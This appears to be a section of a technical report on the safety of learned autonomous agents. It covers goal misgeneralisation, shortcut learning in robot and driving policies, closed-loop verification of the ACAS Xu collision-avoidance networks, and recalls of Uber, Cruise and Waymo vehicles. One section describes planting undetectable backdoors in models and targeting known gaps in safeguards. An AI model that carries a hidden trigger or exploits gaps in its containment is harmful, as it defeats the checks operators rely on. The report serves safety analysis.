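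A success rate can hide which goal an agent has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and *CoinRun* describes it as plausible that the small difference came only from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can collect them without pursuing them. The 59% figure alone could be mistaken for evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin clumsily.

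The remedy is to train on levels that separate the two aims. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If such levels are much rarer, the agent has almost no incentive to learn to seek the coin. When a fraction $q$ of levels has the coin elsewhere, an agent that ignores it loses at most $10q$ in average reward. At 2% that is 0.2 out of 10. At one level in 10,000 it is 0.001, a loss that training might never correct if it stops slightly short of the best policy.

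*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training comes close to the highest average reward, but not when training minimises the worst-case regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best achievable result. In the example, the regret on a level with a misplaced coin is 10 however rare such levels are. In simple grid worlds, regret-based training methods did better than the standard method but did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. They also require someone to have included misplaced coins among the possible training levels.

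Retraining does not reliably erase an earlier goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to find one coloured shape each in small mazes, then retrained copies on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object, fitted to the other pairs, predicted the more popular object of a new pair 90% of the time. Features of the first goal still attracted agents after retraining, even when the second goal lacked them.

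Two agents with the same final reward and the same results on their final task can therefore behave differently elsewhere because of what they learned earlier. No interface description contains that history. Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour from the training history, but only in mazes simple enough for them to control every detail. Their result gives some support to the training records that EASA and the York method call for.

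### Robots and cars that are right for the wrong reason

The same thing happens to policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm on two tasks, filming each from a different camera position. When they gave it the instruction for the second task with the camera in the first task's position, the arm did the first task. It had learned to choose the task from the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

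They measured how far a task and a viewpoint give each other away, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two sets of demonstrations that share no tasks and no viewpoints, the value is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per set, $C$ is 0 and the viewpoint gives the task away completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and the value falls to a third. Variety has to be of the right kind, however. When Xing and colleagues went from two viewpoints to ten in simulation but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success in new combinations dropped to zero. On the real arm, demonstrations of a third object filmed from both positions raised success from 20% to 75%.

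In those experiments, an outside test found the fault and also suggested the cure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They tested six policies on simulated tasks, swapping the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

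More vision training would be the wrong remedy for π0.5, although an engineer watching this would suspect that the robot cannot locate the object. The part of the network that handles the object's name was drawing on the image at the object's new position 6.4 times as strongly as on the average part of the picture. So Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside the network, where the instruction can influence movement along two routes, one through the image, which locates the named object, and one straight to the movement commands. They counted successful reaches for the moved object under a stricter rule that left out ambiguous cases.

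| Connection blocked in π0.5 | Reaches for the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image | 0 |
| Direct route | 64 |

The network had located the object and used that information, but the direct route sent the arm back to the old place. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same spot, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. No amount of testing in those scenes would have shown that the two routes could send the arm to different places.

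This is the best evidence here for examining a policy's internals. Moving the object exposed the failure without internal access, but the policy's resulting movement could have had several causes. Strengthening one internal route and suppressing the other, without retraining, raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. Most attempts still failed, and in π0, an older policy of the same family, neither cut produced a single reach for the moved object, so the diagnosis applies to only one network. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also reports that a policy that had picked the wrong target still followed that target when somebody moved it, so its skill was intact and only its choice was wrong.

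In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited pedestrians out of real camera frames and compared the paths that driving policies planned with and without them. They ran six policies on 246 scenes at three speeds. In 787 of the 4,428 combinations, the path planned from the edited frames came within a metre of where the pedestrian went, so seeing the pedestrian should have changed the plan. In 15 of those cases (1.9%), the plan shifted by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance when the pedestrian was visible. Darkening the images to look like night, which should change nothing, moved the plans further on average than removing the pedestrian did.

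A policy can look careful partly because it doesn't go far, as DiffusionDrive did when it kept clear of people but typically planned to cover half the distance the human driver covered. SimLingo, the system for which Yu and colleagues wrote a safety case, planned to go more than twice as far as the human. In the scenes where its plan clearly shifted, it moved towards the pedestrian in 32 and away in 13. SimLingo had trained only in a simulator, so real images were new to it.

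The policies planned but did not drive, and because the recorded car was standing still in most scenes, the team supplied speeds at which it had not been travelling. The 1.9% is therefore not a collision rate. No one showed that these policies pursue some other aim, but like the CoinRun agent, they get a good score from something other than the behaviour people think they are scoring.

#### What containment does about a wrong aim

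Analysts who assume that the agent may issue any command can respond to these experiments that the cause of a command does not matter if the rest of the system can handle every command. For many hazards they are right. A safeguard that stops the arm before it touches a person works equally well whether the arm was following the instruction, the viewpoint or neither. A car with a sound braking rule and a way of detecting people that does not depend on the network will stop for the pedestrian whatever the network planned.

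Limits on speed, force and position cannot stop a robot from handing someone the wrong bottle of medicine, because the movements are as smooth and slow as those for handing over the right one. To catch the mistake, a safeguard would need its own way of working out which bottle the person asked for, which is the job the network was meant to do.

This kind of hazard is harder to notice when the agent is competent. An agent that has lost its skills tends to run into its limits, and every override alerts people that something is wrong, but an agent that skilfully follows the wrong aim may never trigger an override. Langosco and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a capable agent with a wrong aim can be more dangerous than an incapable one.

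### One decision and many decisions

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each second it either advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for onboard computers, and then built a prototype that compressed it into 45 small neural networks taking up less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could prove statements about such networks for every input in a region, not only for sampled inputs, and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

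| Property of one decision | Result |
|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | False for 35 of 36 networks |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer within the time allowed |
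| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" just before, the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | False |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. This suggests that a single decision is the wrong unit of analysis. The ten properties are still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) records that the main verification contest included 186 checks based on them in its 2026 round.

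A property of one decision has the form "for every state $x$ in region $R$, the command $\pi(x)$ is in the set $A$". Safety is a claim about a whole sequence:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, \pi(x_t)), \qquad x_t \notin H \text{ for all } t$$

Here $F$ gives the next state and $H$ is the set of near collisions. The property doesn't determine which allowed command the network picks or where the aircraft goes as a result, and the network makes its next decision from that new state.

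Suppose two aircraft approach head-on from 16,000 feet apart, each at 200 feet per second, so that they would meet in 40 seconds. The network on one of them alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn, each at 3 degrees per second. This obeys the rule that the network must advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead. But the aircraft's heading only varies between 0 and 3 degrees, so it moves about 210 feet sideways in the 40 seconds. The two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, which counts as a near collision. A steady left turn would have moved the aircraft more than 500 feet aside in the first ten seconds.

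#### The closed-loop result

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the sequences. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 pieces and worked backwards from each one. They identified the states one second earlier that could have led there, and checked whether the networks would have given the necessary advice in those states. They repeated this step until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. A chain that reaches that distance is a complete encounter that begins safely and ends in a near collision. They rounded each state to a grid to keep the number of states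 finite, and replayed every suspect encounter on the original networks.

The search usually found a genuine near collision within a minute. In one, the system ordered a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the intruder approached from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the system turned it back in. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end, just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft and the number encoding its bearing jumped from $-\pi$ to $\pi$.

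Random simulation finds such cases slowly. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number the networks' developers had used, but with ideal sensors and starting conditions spread evenly over the operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. With the aircraft closing vertically as well, the average was 0.07 per batch, so a tester running a single batch would have had about a 93% chance of seeing none.

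A proof also established safety in part of the range, for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes, but it applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. The original networks failed again at 964 feet per second.

The method is an analysis from outside, since it only runs the networks and records what they advise, without looking at the weights. It found unsafe sequences that the earlier checks of ten properties could not reveal, because each property concerned a single decision. Rounding works here because a few numbers describe an encounter, whereas a camera image has far too many possible values to try them all.

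Another way to close the gap is to make every decision match a reference. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared the output of simplified collision avoidance networks with the original table at every grid point. The networks matched the table on at least 97% of the data, and a small extra table overrides them on the rest. Full agreement carries over to sequences of decisions, because a network that always gives the table's answer produces the same flights. But the match holds only at the grid points, and a real aircraft is nearly always between them. Any unsafe sequence that the original table produces also remains.

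The worst-case view handles harmful sequences of commands well when its safeguard checks the state of the aircraft, because the order of the commands then cannot matter. With ACAS Xu, however, the network would itself be the safeguard. Analysts who assume that it may give any advice have to list "turns into the path of an intruder that would have missed" as a hazard and find another layer to prevent the collision. If there is none, they need evidence about what the network does.

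### Behaviour that somebody planted

Hidden behaviour can also be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient testing of inputs and outputs will find. It also proves that for some kinds of model the behaviour stays undetectable even with full access to the weights. The proof concerns classifiers, not controllers, but a buyer who can only run a finished policy has little reason to expect testing to work better on it.

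This result is a problem for both alternatives to the worst-case view. A clean test record bounds the failure rate only if use resembles the tests, and someone who plants a behaviour can choose a trigger that the tests will not contain. The second half of the result challenges proposals to inspect the weights instead.

Containment, by contrast, does not depend on finding the behaviour. A geofence that holds against every command also holds against commands from a planted behaviour. This benefits the X-62A's operators, who fly agents from outside suppliers behind the same safety trips.

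The case for treating the autonomy as a black box is weaker if the safeguard has gaps. An accidental fault will seldom hit a rare gap, but someone who knows the safeguard can target it deliberately. Engineers might accept a rare gap with an agent they trained themselves, but if the policy comes from a stranger, they should fix the gap or exclude the conditions where it occurs from the operating domain. Records of who trained the network, and on what, help more with this risk than further test flights.

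### The same fault in every machine

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power failure put out the traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a confirmation check before it goes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests led to a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some blocking junctions. The company suspended the service until Sunday evening.

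For a single car, asking for help and waiting is a good fallback, but it becomes a hazard when too many cars do it at once. If 500 cars each need an answer once in ten hours, and staff can give 200 answers an hour, they can easily handle the 50 requests an hour. If a blackout makes every car ask once an hour, 500 requests arrive each hour and the queue grows by 300 an hour. After twenty minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will stand still for half an hour. An analyst who examined one car would find nothing wrong with any request, because the hazard appears only in a diagram that includes the fleet and the staff.

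Stopped cars can also block one another. Images show robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis, and clearing them may be difficult under an approach that treats each vehicle as independent, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Checking containment vehicle by vehicle has this weakness, because each car can stay inside its own safe set while the cars together block a street.

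These accounts don't show that a neural network's weights caused the requests. An ordinary rule may have caused them, and a fleet running on written rules could fail in the same way. But cars with identical weights share everything they learned in training, including any shortcut like the robot arm's, so the same unusual scene can trigger it in all of them at once. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a fleet-wide software change three days after the outage. An operator can correct every car in one step, which is impossible with human drivers, but a new mistake would spread just as fast.

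### People who expect the usual

Containment often includes a person, such as the XQ-58A's remote pilot, who could disable the agent at any time. People decide when to step in partly by what they expect the agent to do, and watching an agent that has learned the wrong goal can give them false expectations. Anyone who had watched the CoinRun agent on its training levels would have thought it was trying to reach the coin. A safety driver who sees a car keep away from pedestrians for weeks will conclude that it yields to them, when it may only have been driving slowly.

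Suppose a supervisor needs one second to stop a robot arm that is obviously misbehaving, but three seconds if the movement at first looks normal. At half a metre per second, the arm travels 0.5 metres in the first case and 1.5 metres in the second. A worst-case analysis should use the longer distance, which a reaction-time test with an obviously faulty agent would not provide.

STPA can identify a misunderstanding of the software as a cause of the supervisor's late reaction, as it does for the operator in the carrier-landing example. Correcting that misunderstanding for a learned agent requires first finding out what the agent is doing. Telling the supervisor that the agent may do anything, as the worst-case assumption implies, is accurate but gives them nothing specific to watch for.

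## What accidents and recalls of automated vehicles show

A supervisor with nothing specific to watch for may stop watching. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing with an automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had been streaming a television show on a phone. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, uses the car's data to show second by second how the software classified the woman.

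### The Tempe crash

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
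| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough to produce a track, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It did not assume that people might cross roads away from crossings. It could have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

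The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms, and the car did not warn the operator when this pause began. By the end of the pause, braking within Uber's limits could not prevent the collision, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was moving at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

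The braking limits show how early a safeguard would have had to act. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². From 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the car covers 25.7 m in that time and slows to 15.1 m/s, so the distance it needs to stop is

$$25.7 + \frac{15.1^2}{2 \cdot 7} \approx 42 \text{ m}$$

A little over two seconds before impact, the car was 42 m away and its software was predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane. A safeguard that relied on the same predictions would have let the car continue, even with a sound braking rule.

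The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

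The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last curve. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

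After the crash, Uber addressed nearly every cause. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and no longer waited one second before braking hard. It could also brake hard to lessen an impact, and Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³. Uber left Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and braked in time.

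On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's filing. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car pulled forward into a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. The officer's order still applied when the sensors could not detect it, so the car needed a memory of it to drive safely. Waymo completed the recall's software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

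### A fallback that caused the harm

In October 2023 a robotaxi of Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged the person while trying to pull over. According to Cruise's description, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still after hitting someone close to the ground in front of it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected vehicles. The company paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and updated the software.

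Mehmood and colleagues suggested that an autonomous car's fallback be to steer to the roadside and stop. This is sensible after most crashes, since a car stopped in a live lane risks another collision. But if a person is under the car, pulling over is an unsafe control action. Containment then fails even though every part of the safeguard carries out its commands correctly, because nobody required the space under the car to be clear before it moves.

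Cruise estimated that, without the update, its cars might have had another crash of this kind, serious enough to injure someone badly, once in 10 million to 100 million miles, Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports. If such events happen once in $m$ miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ miles is

$$1 - e^{-n/m}$$

A fleet driving five million miles would have a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the problem. For a 95% chance, it would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles, and the upper figure is more than Waymo's total driverless mileage. Driving more miles is a slow way to find a fault like this, which an analyst could find at a desk by asking when pulling over would be harmful.

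### Poles, school buses and closed lanes

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that all had to be present. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. Waymo updated the software and the map within about two weeks.

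*the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog comment on the recall, asks how a low damage score for poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The list of conditions may partly explain this. If, as the comment guesses, the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, ordinary driving would seldom expose the low score.

The school bus case arose from an interaction between a software change and an older feature. Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event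 to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded. Engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles so that they no longer ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading pupils. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 repair was adequate,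 because most of the reported incidents came after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones followed a similar course. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in April and May of cars entering construction zones, seven of them on a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had prioritised other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway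 trips nationwide, then recalled all 4,488 vehicles without a final remedy.

Perception worked in the last of these cases. On 20 April 2026 an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim repair that narrows the operating domain without changing the driving software. It uses weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that may flood.

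### Learned parts, written rules and missing requirements

The table gives the likeliest reading of each case. "Probably learned" is an inference from how such systems usually work.

| Case | Fault | Kind of cause | Could a separate safeguard have contained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Discarded positions, no goal of crossing mid-block, delayed braking | Written rules and a missing requirement; the unstable labels were probably learned | Very likely, with Volvo's brake |
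| Cruise | Pulled over with a person in the way | Missing requirement; the detection may be learned | Only by detecting a person under the car |
| Utility pole | Low damage score, missing map edge | Score probably learned; map incomplete | Yes, by avoiding every fixed object |
| School bus, 2025 | New predictions triggered an old feature | Wrong ranking of aims; predictions probably learned | Only by reading the bus's signals |
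| School bus, January 2026 | Wrong answer from remote staff | Human error | Only by reading the bus's signals |
| Freeway zones | Wrong ranking, or zone not recognised | Either or both | Partly, with a list of planned closures |
| Flooded road | Slowed but did not stop | Missing requirement | Yes, since the car had detected the water |
| Officer's signal | Order lost when the officer was hidden | Probably a missing requirement | Only with a memory of the order |

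Several of these failures would have happened to a car with no neural network in it. A hand-written tracker that discarded its tracking history would have failed in Tempe too, and a remote worker can give a wrong answer to any machine. This supports Nolte and colleagues, who trace many failures that people blame on AI to gaps in the specification. The support is weak, however, because the documents seldom identify the learned parts. In Waymo's recall reports on the pole, the buses, the freeway zones and the flood, the space for the cause of the defect is empty or marked "not reported".

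### What each view would have caught

An outside analyst could easily have listed most of the unsafe control actions. Failing to brake for a person and driving on past a school bus are ordinary entries for a car, and an analyst can derive them from STPA's four types without knowing the software. But the method looks more effective in hindsight. "Pulls over with a person underneath" is obvious now, whereas an analyst in 2022 might have stopped at "fails to pull over after a collision" and made the hazard worse by requiring the car to pull over.

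The cases differ more in whether a separate safeguard could have contained the hazard than in whether an analyst could have listed it. Where the hazard is a collision with something solid, a simple brake with its own sensors has a good chance of preventing it. Such a brake might also stop for a plastic bag, which the damage score in the pole case was presumably meant to avoid. Where the hazard depends on what a signal means, a safeguard has to read flashing lights or an officer's hand, which is a large part of the driving task. A crude rule that a car stay put after any collision until a person has checked would have prevented the dragging. But cars would then block lanes after minor bumps, and the San Francisco blackout showed that cars waiting for people can become a hazard themselves.

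Measurement was more useful for detecting faults than for preventing them. Waymo's monitoring detected a rise in school bus events, and the repair began to reach the cars 44 days after the first event. During those weeks, the software was in effect being tested on public roads. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, because no car hit anyone and a fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers while still passing school buses illegally.

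Uber's record before the Tempe crash, which also looked reassuring, was for cars supervised by human operators, with two in each car for most of the period. Its test cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, and between September 2016 and the crash, the test car was the striking vehicle in only two of 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. These figures are little evidence of how safe the car was without effective supervision, as it was when it hit the pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block, because its operators had reported it and were trained for it, but its software had no goal for pedestrians in that situation.

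Analysts with access to the design could have found the Tempe fault on paper. The rule that discarded an object's history, the one-second pause, and the ranking that sent cars past school buses were all design decisions. DeepSTPA and UniSTPA, the two extensions of STPA described earlier, are meant to reveal such decisions. None of the documents on these cases explains why a trained network gave the output it did, so the cases cannot test methods that analyze learned weights. They do show that finding one cause is not enough. Waymo found and repaired a cause for the bus violations and for the freeway incursions, but both kinds of event happened again.

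### Limits of the evidence

Accident reports favour internal explanations because investigators have to look for them. The NTSB must determine a probable cause, and it had every classification the Uber software made. A reader who starts from such a report will naturally conclude that the internal cause was what mattered, even in the Tempe crash, where the car already had a brake that would probably have worked without anyone knowing the cause.

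Accident and recall records seldom include hazards that a safeguard contained. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 dangerous commands and its safeguard stops 990. The ten that get through may lead to ten reports, each describing a failed safeguard, and together they would make containment look useless even though it worked 99% of the time. The same bias hides internal faults that never led to a crash, so it does not consistently count for or against treating the autonomy as a black box.

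Another weakness of recall reports is that manufacturers write them and decide how much to disclose about the fault. Companies also supply some of the evidence that their repairs work, as Uber did with its simulation. The school bus repair shows why outsiders should wait for service data.

A few cases also do not establish rates. Even when the mileage is known exactly, a single event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than two hundredfold. Cruise's own estimate for its defect spanned a factor of ten. Comparing the three views by their results would require records, from fleets with known mileage, of both the dangerous commands that safeguards stopped and those they missed. For the vehicles in these cases, the public documents cover only the commands that safeguards missed.
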